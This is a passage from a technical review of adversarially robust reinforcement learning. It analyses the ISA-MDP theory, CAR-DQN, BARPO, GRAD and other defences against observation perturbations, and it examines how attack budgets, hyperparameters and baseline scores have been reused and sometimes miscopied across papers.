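B*(s) = { ŝ in B(s) : argmaxₐ Q*(ŝ, a) = argmaxₐ Q*(s, a) }

In 2024, Li, Zhang and colleagues assumed that B*(s) equals B(s) in every state. In *Towards Optimal Adversarial Robust Reinforcement Learning with Infinity Measurement Error* (2025), they replaced this assumption with the intrinsic state-adversarial Markov decision process (ISA-MDP), which is an SA-MDP with B* in place of B.

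A two-state game shows how both theories can be right. In state 1, pressing the left button earns 1 per step and pressing the right button earns nothing. In state 2, the rewards are swapped. The agent stays in the state where it starts, and its policy depends only on what it currently sees. With γ = 0.9, a reward of 1 at every step totals 10 after discounting. Each table cell gives the value from state 1, then from state 2.

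| Policy | No attack | SA-MDP attacker | ISA-MDP attacker |
|---|---|---|---|
| Press the button that pays in the state shown | 10 and 10 | 0 and 0 | 10 and 10 |
| Always left | 10 and 0 | 10 and 0 | 10 and 0 |
| Always right | 0 and 10 | 0 and 10 | 0 and 10 |
| Coin toss | 5 and 5 | 5 and 5 | 5 and 5 |

The SA-MDP attacker may show the agent either state. Always pressing left is best from state 1 and always pressing right is best from state 2, so no single policy is best from both. The ISA-MDP attacker has to show the true state because the two states have different best actions, so the ordinary best policy keeps its full value. The two theories don't contradict each other, because they make different assumptions about the attacker.

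### What the restriction removes

For a policy that follows Q* exactly, the ISA-MDP result comes almost directly from the definition. Whatever state the attacker picks from B*(s), the policy still takes an action that is optimal in the true state, so the attack does not reduce its return. The result matters in practice only if B* is nearly as large as B.

Li and colleagues offer a theorem in support. If Q* is continuous, B and B* differ only in states within ε of a tie between two actions. If Q* has jumps, they can also differ in some states near the jumps. Li and colleagues estimate the share of all such states at around εᵈ, where d is the number of dimensions of the state. For an image, that share would be vanishingly small.

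That estimate holds when there are finitely many ties. But in two or more dimensions, regions with different best actions meet along a boundary, and every point on the boundary is a tie. The share of exceptional states then shrinks in proportion to ε, which is much slower than εᵈ. For example, if one straight boundary crosses a unit square and ε = 0.01, the exceptional states fill a strip that covers 2% of the square, whereas a single tied point would make only 0.04% of it exceptional.

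The share of exceptional states is also a poor measure of the harm, because an attacker can steer the agent towards them. On the walkway, for example, the robot goes wrong when it observes square 4 as square 2. The ISA-MDP excludes this misreading because the correct steps from the two squares are opposite.

How reasonable the restriction is depends on the task. It seems plausible for Atari at a budget of 1/255, because changing each pixel by one grey level will almost never turn one frame the game draws into another that calls for a different move. A person looking at the attacked frame would still know what to do, so the damage comes from errors in the network.

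It seems much less plausible for robots. Li and colleagues' proofs assume a finite list of actions, but a robot's best motor command usually shifts a little whenever its sensor readings change, so B*(s) would contain almost none of B(s). An approximate version of the result might still hold, because a slightly wrong command often reduces reward only a little, but it would need a different proof.

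### Why a small average error is not enough

If the ordinary optimal policy is robust, the fragility of DQN agents needs explaining, because they train towards that policy. Li and colleagues argue that a trained network only approximates Q*, and that ordinary training keeps the error small only on average, so it can still be large in tiny regions.

Suppose states are numbers between 0 and 1, moving left is worth 0.5 more than moving right in every state, and the attacker can shift the observation by up to 0.01. The network's Q-values are exact except in 50 evenly spaced spikes, each 0.0002 wide, where the value of moving right is 1 too high. Without an attack, the agent chooses the wrong action in 1% of states, and the average error in the value of moving right is 0.01. But the nearest spike is never more than 0.01 away, so the attacker can always make the agent move right. Making the spikes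 narrower lowers the average error but doesn't stop the attack.

The maximum error is 1, no matter how narrow the spikes are. If the maximum error were below 0.25, which is half of the left action's lead, no observation could change the agent's choice.

Li and colleagues prove that there is an environment where a Q-function with an arbitrarily small average error, or average squared error, can still be attacked successfully in every state, whereas a small maximum error limits successful attacks to about a 2ε share of states. Those states lie in a band around the point where the best action changes. Even a perfect Q-function can be attacked there, and the ISA-MDP excludes these states.

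Q* is unknown during training, so DQN reduces the Bellman error instead of the distance to Q*. The Bellman error is the gap between Q(s, a) and the reward plus the discounted value of the best next action. If the largest Bellman error over all states and actions is e, then Q differs from Q* by at most e/(1 − γ), or 100e when γ = 0.99, but a small average Bellman error gives no such limit.

### CAR-DQN

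Li and colleagues' method, CAR-DQN (consistent adversarial robust deep Q-network), therefore trains on an approximation of the largest Bellman error. For each recorded step i, it finds the permitted observation with the largest error:

errorᵢ = max over ŝ in B(sᵢ) of | rᵢ + γ maxₐ′ Q(sᵢ′, a′) − Q(ŝ, aᵢ) |

The target comes from the true state because the environment never continues from the false one. In a smooth environment, using the true state instead of the false one changes the loss by at most an amount proportional to ε. The errors in a batch are then weighted in proportion to exp(errorᵢ/λ). With λ = 1, three steps with errors of 1, 2 and 3 get weights of 0.09, 0.24 and 0.67. As λ approaches 0, only the largest error counts, and as λ approaches infinity, all errors count equally.

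SA-DQN adds a separate penalty to the ordinary loss, and the two can conflict. CAR-DQN uses a single loss that trains Q(s, a) and Q(ŝ, a) towards the same target. The maximum over observations is again hard to compute, so Li and colleagues trained one version with interval bounds and another with PGD.

The table compares the version trained on bounds with RADIAL-DQN. Both groups of agents trained with a perturbation budget of 1/255. Each score under attack is the lower of two results, one from ten-step PGD and one from an attack that makes the agent's preferred action less likely.

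| Game | RADIAL, no attack | CAR, no attack | RADIAL, 1/255 | CAR, 1/255 | RADIAL, 3/255 | CAR, 3/255 | RADIAL, 5/255 | CAR, 5/255 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pong | 21.0 | 21.0 | 21.0 | 21.0 | 21.0 | 21.0 | 4.9 | 21.0 |
| Freeway | 33.1 | 33.2 | 33.3 | 33.2 | 33.3 | 32.3 | 29.0 | 27.6 |
| BankHeist | 1,342 | 1,350 | 1,342 | 1,347 | 1,329 | 1,332 | 733 | 1,191 |
| RoadRunner | 46,224 | 49,398 | 45,990 | 47,526 | 42,036 | 28,588 | 23,248 | 15,592 |

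CAR-DQN loses almost no reward under attack at the perturbation budget used in training, and on BankHeist and RoadRunner it also outscores the vanilla DQN's natural rewards of 1,317 and 41,492. Some of that gain may come from the defended agents' extra 4.5 million training steps. The gap between natural and attack reward is nearly the same for RADIAL-DQN, so the small gap can't be attributed specifically to CAR-DQN's loss function.

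At larger budgets, CAR-DQN does much better than RADIAL-DQN on Pong and BankHeist (5/255), but RADIAL-DQN is well ahead on RoadRunner (3/255 and 5/255). However, neither attack in the table accounts for how a perturbation affects later steps. A learned attacker had already cut RADIAL-DQN's RoadRunner score at 3/255 to less than 1,400, and CAR-DQN's scores may overstate its robustness just as much.

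Li and colleagues tested the theory by changing the loss. The table gives scores under PGD at 1/255.

| Training loss | Pong | Freeway | BankHeist | RoadRunner |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Average Bellman error, true observations only | −21.0 | 0.0 | 27 | 0 |
| Worst observation at each step, steps weighted equally (λ = ∞) | 20.7 | 30.9 | 1,316 | 36,760 |
| Worst observation at each step, larger errors weighted more (λ = 1) | 21.0 | 33.2 | 1,357 | 48,230 |
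| Worst observation at each step, only the largest error used (λ = 0) | 21.0 | 31.5 | 1,289 | 24,540 |

They conclude that the maximum error is essential by comparing the top row with the λ = 1 row, but those two losses differ in two ways. The rows between and below them show that most of the robustness comes from using the worst observation near each state, even when the loss takes a plain average over states. Concentrating on the states with the largest errors adds a smaller gain. Using only the largest error, which is closest to the theory, is the worst of the three on RoadRunner because it leaves the rest of the batch unused.

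### Stuck on safe, low-return policies

Even if a policy exists that is both optimal and robust, training may not find it. In *On the Tension Between Optimality and Adversarial Robustness in Policy Optimization* (2026, first posted in December 2025), Li, Lv and colleagues compare ordinary training, which maximises the natural return, with training that maximises the return under the strongest attacker. They prove, under smoothness assumptions, that training against the strongest attacker approaches a stationary policy, one that no small adjustment would improve. Earlier work had proved the same of ordinary training, but in neither case is the policy guaranteed to be the best overall.

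In practice, the two kinds of training produce very different results. On HalfCheetah, ordinary PPO earned a natural reward of 5,048 but −213 under the worst attack. The agent trained against the strongest attacker earned a natural reward of only 1,412 but still earned 1,079 under the worst attack.

Li and colleagues attribute this to the shape of the objective. A policy's return under the strongest attack is never higher than its natural return. The gap is small for robust policies and large for fragile ones, so fragile policies form valleys in the objective that separate robust policies.

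A hypothetical robot can crawl, run clumsily or run well, with natural returns of 1,400, 3,000 and 5,000. Ordinary training moves it from each gait to the next because the return keeps rising. Under the strongest attack, the returns might be 1,100, 200 and 3,000, because a clumsy runner is easy to trip. If a crawling robot is training against this attack, its return falls as soon as it starts to run, so it goes back to crawling. In an environment with two states and two actions, Li and colleagues found that about a third of starting policies ended up at a stationary policy of low value.

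### BARPO: a weaker attacker during training

Their remedy, BARPO (bilevel adversarially robust policy optimization), still maximises the return under attack but changes what the attacker wants:

max over π of V(π under ν), where ν(s) = argmax over ŝ in B(s) of D_KL( π(·|s) ‖ π(·|ŝ) )

The attacker tries to change the agent's action distribution as much as possible, regardless of the return. The maximal action difference attack and SA-PPO's penalty use the same objective. SA-PPO discourages any change in the action, whereas BARPO discourages only changes that lower the return.

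Li and colleagues justify the substitution with a theorem about perturbations found by gradient steps that lower the return. When the KL divergence is small, these perturbations reduce the return by at least an amount proportional to the divergence. The theorem does not imply that the perturbation with the largest divergence does the most harm. The valleys are shallower because the substitute attacker is weaker.

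BARPO also mixes in the ordinary PPO objective. To separate the effects of the two changes, Li and colleagues also added that objective to training against the strongest attacker. Each cell in the table gives natural reward and then worst-attack reward, which is the lowest reward under six attacks, including SA-RL and PA-AD. The last column comes from the 2025 ISA-MDP paper, which adapts the CAR loss to PPO and reports the same scores for SA-PPO.

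| Robot | Vanilla PPO | Strongest attacker | Strongest attacker plus ordinary objective | BARPO | SA-PPO | CAR-PPO |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hopper | 3,081 / 79 | 2,101 / 1,001 | 3,699 / 1,130 | 3,684 / 1,340 | 3,518 / 1,286 | 3,711 / 1,652 |
| Walker2d | 4,662 / 336 | 2,095 / 1,270 | 4,206 / 2,496 | 4,732 / 2,699 | 4,875 / 997 | 4,755 / 4,303 |
| HalfCheetah | 5,048 / −213 | 1,412 / 1,079 | 4,997 / 1,086 | 4,837 / 3,181 | 4,780 / 1,443 | 5,053 / 4,860 |
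| Ant | 5,381 / −3,107 | 1,709 / 1,648 | 5,390 / 1,185 | 5,024 / 2,825 | 5,367 / 2,355 | 5,029 / 3,099 |

SA-PPO achieves higher natural reward than training against the strongest attacker on all four robots, and higher worst-attack reward on three. So the large loss of natural reward comes from training against the strongest attacker, and that degree of robustness is possible without it.

Adding the ordinary objective is enough to escape the low-return policies. On HalfCheetah, it raised the natural reward from 1,412 to 4,997, while the worst-attack reward stayed at about 1,080. Also replacing the strongest attacker with BARPO's weaker one raised the worst-attack reward to 3,181. On Ant, the ordinary objective made the agent less robust, but BARPO's weaker attacker more than made up for the loss. Even without the ordinary objective, BARPO's natural reward was roughly double that of training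 against the strongest attacker, with gains from 75% on Hopper to 156% on HalfCheetah.

BARPO's advantage over SA-PPO is large on Walker2d and HalfCheetah. On Hopper the gap is 54, well within the variation between episodes. BARPO's main comparison leaves out CAR-PPO, whose worst-attack reward is higher than BARPO's on all four robots. But CAR-PPO is sensitive to its settings. On Walker2d its worst-attack reward was 1,098 with λ = 10, 4,303 with λ = 100 and 1,362 with λ = 1,000. The table reports the result for λ = 100.

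In these results, robust agents lose little natural reward. BARPO earns 4% less than vanilla PPO on HalfCheetah and 7% less on Ant, but about 2% more on Walker2d and 20% more on Hopper. This finding depends on the baseline, however. The vanilla HalfCheetah agent in the 2021 comparison with learned attackers earned 7,117, about 2,000 more than any agent in the table. BARPO also still loses between a third and two thirds of its natural reward under the worst attack.

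### Perturbations that change gradually

BARPO weakens the attacker only to make training easier. Other researchers doubt that the strongest attacker is the right one to prepare for.

In most of the attacks so far, the attacker chooses each perturbation independently of the last, so a sensor may read far too high at one step and far too low at the next. Real disturbances tend to persist, as when a sensor slowly drifts. Liang, Sun and colleagues (2023), in *Game-Theoretic Robust RL Handles Temporally-Coupled Perturbations*, train agents for disturbances of this kind. One can describe them by adding a second limit to the usual budget:

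|δₜ₊₁ − δₜ| ≤ ε̄ for every component

where δₜ is the perturbation at step t. With ε = 0.15 and ε̄ = 0.03, an attacker needs ten steps to move a reading from one edge of the box to the other.

Any sequence that obeys both limits is also allowed under the first limit alone, so the best coupled attack can't do more harm than the best ordinary attack with the same ε. Yet Li and colleagues report that the coupled attack degraded robust agents more than earlier attacks had. If the budgets were equal, the earlier attacks must have missed harmful sequences that the first limit allowed. They may have missed steady pushes in one direction, since an attack that plans one step at a time does nothing to sustain such a push.

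Liang and colleagues' defence, GRAD, treats the agent and the attacker as players in a zero-sum game in which neither sees everything. It looks for an approximate equilibrium, where neither player can gain much by changing only its own strategy. The agent's equilibrium strategy has to hold up against every attacker in the game. ATLA also trains an agent against a learning attacker, but each update prepares the agent for the current attacker, so the agent may forget how to handle earlier ones.

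In robot control tasks, Liang and colleagues found GRAD more robust than earlier methods against both coupled perturbations, which change slowly, and independent ones, which can jump suddenly. Training against coupled perturbations prepares the agent for disturbances that resemble real faults. But an equilibrium for slowly changing perturbations does not guarantee robustness to sudden jumps, so GRAD's robustness to independent perturbations has been shown only for the attacks tested.

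### Choosing among several policies after deployment

Well-protected sensors may limit how often and how strongly an attacker can attack. In *Beyond Worst-case Attacks*, Liu, Deng and colleagues (2024) therefore seek an agent that performs well under weak attacks or none, while keeping its protection against the strongest. Their method, PROTECTED, trains a small set of policies before deployment and chooses among them afterward.

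The set contains non-dominated policies. A policy is dominated if another does at least as well against every attacker and better against some. In this example, the numbers are average rewards per episode:

| Policy | No attack | Weak attack | Strong attack |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fast | 100 | 60 | 10 |
| Balanced | 90 | 80 | 30 |
| Careful | 60 | 55 | 50 |
| Clumsy | 55 | 50 | 20 |

Careful dominates Clumsy, so the designer can discard Clumsy. Each of the other three is the best choice against one attacker. A designer who prepares only for the worst case would deploy Careful, which earns 60 when nobody attacks. An agent that keeps all three can learn from its rewards that Fast works in that case and earn 100.

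The agent needs time to find out which policy works best, and it is vulnerable in the meantime. If it tries each of the three policies for ten episodes under the strong attack, it averages a reward of 30 per episode, whereas Careful would have earned 50. An attacker can also exploit the adaptation by waiting until the agent has settled on Fast and then attacking at full strength, which cuts the reward to 10 until the agent switches. The method is therefore better suited to attackers that behave consistently over many episodes, and less useful where a single bad episode is unacceptable, as with a car. The agent also needs to observe its rewards after deployment, which WocaR-RL and SA-PPO do not require.

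### Attacks that leave the task solvable

Schott, Gherbi and colleagues (2026), in *Reward-Preserving Attacks For Robust Reinforcement Learning*, keep a single policy and adjust the attacker's strength to the situation. They give the example of an agent that can recover from badly wrong observations in open ground, but for which the same perturbation on a narrow bridge makes crossing impossible, so it never reaches the reward and learns nothing.

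They limit the attacker by what the agent could still achieve. Let Q_nat(s, a) be the best achievable return without an attack, and Q_worst(s, a) the best achievable return under the strongest attack. An attack is α-reward-preserving if a policy adapted to it can still earn at least

Q_worst(s, a) + α [ Q_nat(s, a) − Q_worst(s, a) ]

If the two returns are 100 and 20 and α = 0.6, an attack qualifies only if the agent can still achieve a return of 68 under it. Every attack in the budget qualifies when α = 0, and when α = 1 the agent must still be able to achieve the full return of 100.

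Under this definition, α determines how much ordinary return to give up for a better worst case. Suppose the bridge has a return of 100 without an attack and 20 under the strongest one, and a detour has a return of 90 without an attack. The detour is worth taking roughly when its gain in the worst case exceeds α/(1 − α) times its loss without an attack. At α = 0.6 the factor is 1.5, so the detour's worst-case return must be above 35. At α = 0.3 the factor is about 0.43, so that return must be above about 24.

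The trade-off disappears if the attacker's budget is so large that the strongest attack removes all reward everywhere. Every route is then equally bad in the worst case, and the attacks preserve the ordinary ranking of actions. The agent can still learn from training to recover from false observations, but it no longer learns to prefer safer routes. As in the ISA-MDP, the ordinary optimal policy remains optimal because the model restricts the attacker.

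The achievable returns are unknown in large environments, so Schott and colleagues estimate them with a slowly updated copy of the agent. They train a network to predict the copy's return at 40 attack strengths, and use the predictions to look for the strongest attack that preserves enough of that return. They then draw the actual strength at random, mostly below that value but occasionally above it. The limit is therefore approximate and reflects what the current agent can do, not the best possible agent.

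They tested the method on HalfCheetah by training an existing SAC agent for another 30 million steps, with three random seeds. Agents trained at one fixed attack strength were robust mainly at that strength. Agents trained at random strengths were robust across a wider range, but an agent trained with α = 0.6 earned more reward than they did at every strength tested, and also without an attack.

These results are hard to compare with the earlier ones. The budget here limits the total size of the perturbation (its Euclidean norm) to at most 0.5 in training. The earlier budget of 0.15 on each of HalfCheetah's 17 readings allows a total of up to 0.62, if both groups scale the readings alike. The attacks also used gradients through the agent's own critic, and the main tests did not include a learned attacker.

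The method gives up protection at the most critical moments. During training, the attacker mostly holds back wherever a strong perturbation would ruin the task, so the agent gets little practice with strong perturbations on the bridge. A real attacker has no reason to hold back there. In 2017, both Lin's group and Kos and Song showed that attackers can pick out such moments and save their perturbations for them.

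## How budgets, hyperparameters and baseline scores are passed on

Most of the robot results so far come from attacks with the same four budgets, and in several comparisons one group attacked agents that another group had trained. Since 2020, papers have also reused learning rates, training lengths and even reported scores from earlier papers. Sharing all this makes results easier to compare, but one group's early choice or misprint can affect conclusions for years.

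### One set of PPO settings and its descendants

A hyperparameter is a value that researchers set before training, such as the learning rate, which controls how far each update moves the network's weights. In *Implementation Matters in Deep Policy Gradients*, Engstrom, Ilyas and colleagues (2020) published good PPO settings they had found by searching on three MuJoCo robots. Zhang and colleagues used these settings for vanilla PPO, and then for SA-PPO "without further tuning". For SA-PPO, they searched only over the penalty weight κ, trying six values from 0.003 to 1.

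Zhang and colleagues made two changes. Engstrom's agents were still improving when training stopped, so they trained for longer, 2 million steps on Hopper and Walker2d. On Humanoid, the published settings gave vanilla PPO a reward of only about 2,000, so they searched again and found lower learning rates that gave about 5,000. SA-PPO earned over 6,000 with both the old and new settings. With the old settings, its lead over vanilla PPO would have been more than 4,000 instead of a little over 1,000, mostly because the baseline was badly tuned.

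A year later the same group wrote *Robust Reinforcement Learning on State Observations with Learned Optimal Adversary*, which introduced ATLA. They kept the Hopper and Walker2d settings because these worked well. They had no published settings for Ant and HalfCheetah, so they searched for two learning rates and the weight of a bonus that rewards varied actions. For Ant, they ended up with the same learning rates they had chosen for Humanoid in 2020.

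The 2020 paper lists a policy learning rate of 0.0003 for Walker2d and 0.0004 for Hopper, and the 2021 paper lists the reverse. The value networks' learning rates are swapped too. Since the group used the same settings both times, one list probably has the robots in the wrong order. The values are close, so the harm is likely small.

Sun and colleagues reused the budgets and the released agents to test their PA-AD attack. Li and colleagues trained BARPO with the budget schedule from SA-PPO and WocaR-PPO "without extra tuning". The training budget rises from zero to its full value over the first three quarters of training and then stays there. They also kept the network shape, the 2,048 steps per update and the ten-step search for perturbations, and tried only three values of κ for their own method.

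Zhang and colleagues trained their Atari DQN agents for 6 million frames, where most DQN papers use 20 million, because Atari training takes a lot of computation. They warned that natural rewards might be lower as a result. Sun and colleagues also trained their DQN agents for 6 million frames. RADIAL-DQN builds on the agents that Zhang's group released, and CAR-DQN is trained for the same number of extra steps as RADIAL-DQN, probably to make the two comparable, though this is an inference.

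Venkatesh and colleagues took over none of these settings. They borrowed Sun and Zheng's algorithms instead, and changed one part at a time.

### The budgets

| Source | Hopper | Walker2d | HalfCheetah | Ant | Atari |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Zhang and colleagues, 2020 | 0.075 | 0.05 | – | 0.2 (DDPG only) | 1/255 |
| The ATLA paper, 2021 | 0.075 | 0.05 | 0.15 | 0.15 | – |
| Sun and colleagues, 2021 | 0.075 | 0.05 | 0.15 | 0.15 | 0.0002 to 0.005 for vanilla agents, up to 3/255 for defended ones |
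| Liang and colleagues (WocaR-RL), 2022 | 0.075 | 0.05 | 0.15 | 0.15 | up to 3/255 |
| CAR-DQN, 2024 | – | – | – | – | 1/255 to 5/255 |
| Li and colleagues (BARPO), 2026 | 0.075 | 0.05 | 0.15 | 0.15 | – |

The budgets for Hopper and Walker2d have not changed since 2020, nor those for HalfCheetah and Ant since 2021. Zhang and colleagues describe the permitted observations as states near the true one, such as those within a sensor's error. They do not derive Hopper's 0.075 or Walker2d's 0.05 from any real sensor, and later groups mostly cite the earlier papers. HalfCheetah's budget is three times Walker2d's, although both robots have 17 readings. One plausible reason is that the budgets were set at levels where undefended agents fail and defended ones still function, but no one states this.

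Venkatesh and colleagues explain how they chose their budget. For their continuous grid world, they tried five budgets from 0.25 to 0.5 and picked 0.25 because pessimistic training reduced the agent's attack-free return least at that value. They measured this return with the agent acting greedily, but the agent actually uses a maximin rule, under which the return in that trial was higher at 0.30 (−0.1) than at 0.25 (−3.1). Under either measure, choosing a budget because it favours the defence tends to make the defence look good.

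### Scores that recur

In 2020, Zhang and colleagues' vanilla Hopper agent earned a natural reward of 3,167.6, with a standard deviation of 541.6 over 50 episodes. The ATLA paper and Sun and colleagues both list 3,167 ± 542. Separately trained agents are unlikely to match so closely on both figures, so all three results probably come from the same agent.

Sun and colleagues' results for vanilla agents also match the ATLA paper's on all four robots under random noise, the maximal action difference attack, Robust Sarsa and SA-RL, and only the PA-AD column is new. Liang and colleagues then listed the same natural and worst-attack rewards for PA-ATLA that Sun and colleagues had reported.

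Copying a published score can be better than measuring it again, because the original group may have searched much harder for a strong attack. But one row may then combine searches of different sizes. Sun and colleagues trained 50 PA-AD attackers per agent and compared their results with SA-RL scores that came from 100 to 200 attackers. The larger search favoured SA-RL, the older attack, which makes PA-AD's lead over it more convincing.

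The PA-ATLA paper had to train new SA-RL attackers for its own agents, and it reports using the hyperparameters that suited vanilla PPO. If its search was narrower than the one by Zhang's group, the comparison with ATLA overstates PA-ATLA's robustness to SA-RL.

Some figures are probably copying errors. In the 2020 paper's main results, DDPG agents trained under attack on half of their steps have the same natural rewards and standard deviations as vanilla DDPG agents on all five tasks. The appendix gives different figures, such as 2,694 instead of 3,302 on Hopper. In the ATLA paper, the adversarially trained Walker2d agent has a reward of 4,058 ± 1,410 both without an attack and under the critic attack, and the Ant agent has 3,469 ± 1,139 in both cases.

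### The Walker2d agent with two results

SA-PPO's natural reward on Walker2d is 4,487 in both the 2020 and the 2021 paper. At the same budget, its reward under Robust Sarsa is 2,168 in the 2020 paper and 3,808 in the 2021 paper. The table lists the other results for this agent and the Hopper agent.

| SA-PPO agent | No attack | Random noise | Critic attack | Maximal action difference | Robust Sarsa |
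|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Walker2d, 2020 | 4,487 ± 61 | 4,475 ± 49 | 4,572 ± 52 | 4,343 ± 329 | 2,168 ± 665 |
| Walker2d, 2021 | 4,487 ± 61 | 4,867 ± 39 | 4,875 ± 30 | 3,668 ± 1,789 | 3,808 ± 138 |
| Hopper, 2020 | 3,704 ± 2 | 3,709 ± 24 | 3,698 ± 4 | 3,443 ± 467 | 1,236 ± 50 |
| Hopper, 2021 | 3,705 ± 2 | 2,710 ± 801 | 3,789 ± 15 | 2,652 ± 835 | 1,130 ± 42 |

The group used the same 30 Robust Sarsa settings both times, so a weaker search for attacks does not explain the gap. The random noise results are more informative because random noise involves no search. The two results differ by about 1,000 on Hopper and by 392 on Walker2d, where the difference is more than 40 times what would be expected from averaging over 50 episodes.

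The group most likely attacked a different agent in 2021 but reused the natural reward from 2020. They had trained new agents for the 2021 paper, so other agents were available. A change in how they scaled the observations could also have shifted the scores, but it would have had to raise one agent's reward by nearly 400 and lower the other's by 1,000. The group does not comment on the discrepancy, and their list of settings omits κ for SA-PPO on Walker2d, so it can't be used to determine which explanation is right.

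If this is right, the Walker2d agent attacked in 2021 probably had a natural reward near 4,870, not 4,487. The critic attack, which seemed to raise the reward to 4,875, would then have had almost no effect, and Robust Sarsa would have lowered the reward by about 1,060, not 680. Sun and colleagues repeated the 4,487 figure along with the newer attack scores.

Li and colleagues retrained SA-PPO for the BARPO paper. Their Walker2d agent earned 4,875 without an attack and 2,775 under Robust Sarsa, which is between the two earlier results. Under PA-AD it earned 997, close to the 1,042 that Sun and colleagues had found. The disagreement over Robust Sarsa therefore matters less for the worst case than it seemed to in 2021.

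### Why researchers reuse settings

Zhang and colleagues note that they tuned the shared hyperparameters for PPO and not for SA-PPO. They presumably mention this to show that better tuning did not cause SA-PPO's gains. Venkatesh and colleagues control their comparisons more tightly. Within each comparison, their agents start from the same trained Q-function and face attackers trained in the same way, so they can change only the rule for choosing actions and attribute any difference in score to it.

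Shared settings also let new papers use old results. Li and colleagues ran the official code of earlier defences under identical settings. They also trained on CPUs alone, as earlier groups had, so that running times would be comparable.

Tuning is also harder when the agent trains against a learned attacker. A higher training score usually means better settings in ordinary reinforcement learning, but here it may mean either that the agent is robust or that the attacker is weak. *Robust Reinforcement Learning using Adversarial Populations* (Vinitsky, Du and colleagues, 2020) raises this problem. Suppose an agent earns 4,000 in training with one attacker learning rate and 2,500 with another. The second agent may still be the better one, because the first attacker may have learned nothing. To find out, researchers have to finish training both agents and then test them against a different attack.

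Searching for hyperparameters takes a lot of computing. For ATLA, Zhang's group limited the search by reusing vanilla PPO's learning rates for the agent, trying similar rates for the attacker, and giving the two equal turns without testing other ratios.

### Twenty-one agents and up to 200 attackers

Two agents trained with identical settings can differ a lot, because training starts from random weights and depends on random actions. A researcher who trains once may report a lucky agent. The ATLA paper's protocol is meant to prevent this:

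1. Train 21 agents with the same settings.
2. Attack all of them with random noise, the critic attack, the maximal action difference attack and Robust Sarsa, and record each agent's lowest reward.
3. Rank the agents by that reward and keep the median one, the eleventh.
4. Train 100 to 200 SA-RL attackers against that agent with different settings, and report the most damaging.

The group again fitted 30 Q-functions per agent for Robust Sarsa. They also adapted the SA-RL attackers to each type of agent, using attackers with memory against agents with memory. For an ATLA agent, they tried attacker learning rates from 0.3 to 3 times those of the attacker the agent had trained with. For other agents, they based the range on the agent's own learning rates.

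Only one agent per setup is tested against the learned attackers because those attackers take so long to train. In Sun and colleagues' timings, one SA-RL attacker took 4.9 hours to train on Ant. At that speed, training 100 to 200 attackers would take 20 to 41 days on a single graphics card, and attacking all 21 agents would take more than a year. Li and colleagues say this is why they ran SA-RL and PA-AD on only one of the 17 agents they trained per method, a median agent they picked using attacks that need less compute.

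The protocol is far better than reporting the best run, as Mandlekar's group did in 2017, but the agent that ranks eleventh under the older attacks may not rank eleventh under SA-RL. The published standard deviations can't show how much agents vary between training runs, because they measure only how one agent's reward varies between episodes. With 21 runs, the 97% confidence interval for the method's true median runs from the sixth agent's score to the sixteenth's, and the ATLA results include neither score.

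The large number of attackers is necessary because effective settings can be rare. Only one of Sun and colleagues' 216 SA-RL settings did serious damage to the vanilla Walker2d agent. Trying 10 of those settings at random would have found it about 5% of the time, and trying 100 would have found it 46% of the time. For PA-AD, about a fifth of the settings worked that well, so 10 random tries would have found at least one about 90% of the time.

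### Tuned for vanilla PPO, used for everything

Settings found for vanilla PPO may suit some defences better than others. Zhang's group saw signs of this in its own work. In 2020, the group updated the target network (the copy of the Q-network that supplies training targets) every 2,000 steps for its DQN agents, except for SA-DQN on RoadRunner, which converged better with updates every 32,000 steps. In 2021, ATLA sometimes needed a larger entropy bonus (a reward for varied actions) than vanilla PPO did.

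The results of retraining suggest that tuning matters a good deal. In the table, the "earlier" scores come from Sun and colleagues' paper for SA-PPO and from Liang and colleagues' paper for WocaR-PPO. The "retrained" scores come from agents that Li and colleagues trained for the BARPO paper. The budgets are the same throughout.

| Robot | SA-PPO, no attack, earlier | SA-PPO, no attack, retrained | SA-PPO, PA-AD, earlier | SA-PPO, PA-AD, retrained | WocaR-PPO, worst attack, earlier | WocaR-PPO, worst attack, retrained |
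|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hopper | 3,705 | 3,518 | 856 | 1,286 | 2,390 | 1,171 |
| Walker2d | 4,487 | 4,875 | 1,042 | 997 | 2,722 | 1,064 |
| HalfCheetah | 3,632 | 4,780 | 2,512 | 1,551 | 4,269 | 2,270 |
| Ant | 4,292 | 5,367 | −1,296 | 2,355 | 3,164 | 1,830 |

SA-PPO's Ant agent ran backwards under PA-AD in Sun and colleagues' tests but earned 2,355 in Li and colleagues'. The penalty weight may explain the difference, since Zhang and colleagues had chosen κ = 0.003 for Ant, whereas Li and colleagues searched values from 0.01 to 1. If the two groups scale the penalty in the same way, SA-PPO's well-known failure on Ant was partly due to the choice of κ. A weaker attack is probably not the cause, because Li and colleagues' PA-AD reduced their vanilla Ant agent to −3,107, lower than the −2,580 that Sun and colleagues had reached.

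WocaR-PPO shows the opposite risk. Its worst-attack reward fell by between 42% and 61% when Li and colleagues retrained it. Natural reward also fell, by about 1,300 on HalfCheetah and 1,500 on Ant, so the new attacks can't explain the whole drop. Li and colleagues may have trained WocaR-PPO less well than its inventors did. Rivals have less reason than inventors to tune a method carefully but more reason to search for its weaknesses, so the true worst-attack reward could well lie between the two groups' figures.

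Retraining does not end the inheritance, either. Li's group had reported the same new SA-PPO scores in its 2025 paper on the ISA-MDP.

### More training for the defence

On Hopper, Walker2d and HalfCheetah, ATLA trained for 5 million steps, while SA-PPO and vanilla PPO trained for 2 million. On Ant, ATLA and vanilla PPO both trained for 10 million. Zhang's group says that longer training does not help vanilla PPO against strong attacks, but this does not establish whether it would help SA-PPO.

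Sun and colleagues retrained ATLA, in the version with memory and the smoothness penalty, for only 2 million steps. The table compares it with SA-PPO trained for the same number of steps.

| Robot | SA-PPO, 2 million, SA-RL | ATLA, 2 million, SA-RL | ATLA, 5 million, SA-RL | SA-PPO, 2 million, PA-AD | ATLA, 2 million, PA-AD | ATLA, 5 million, PA-AD |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hopper | 1,076 | 1,172 | 1,772 | 856 | 477 | 1,232 |
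| Walker2d | 2,908 | 2,170 | 3,663 | 1,042 | 516 | 1,224 |
| HalfCheetah | 3,028 | 3,493 | 5,058 | 2,512 | 856 | 2,576 |

With equal training, SA-PPO scored higher than ATLA on all three robots under the PA-AD attack. On Walker2d, the shorter ATLA run scored even lower than the vanilla agent, which earned 804. ATLA's advantage over SA-PPO in the original results therefore depended on its extra training.

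This doesn't make the original comparison wrong. Someone with plenty of computing time wants to know how robust each method eventually becomes, and ATLA needs more than 2 million steps to reach that point. But SA-PPO should then be trained for 5 million steps too, and none of these papers includes that run.

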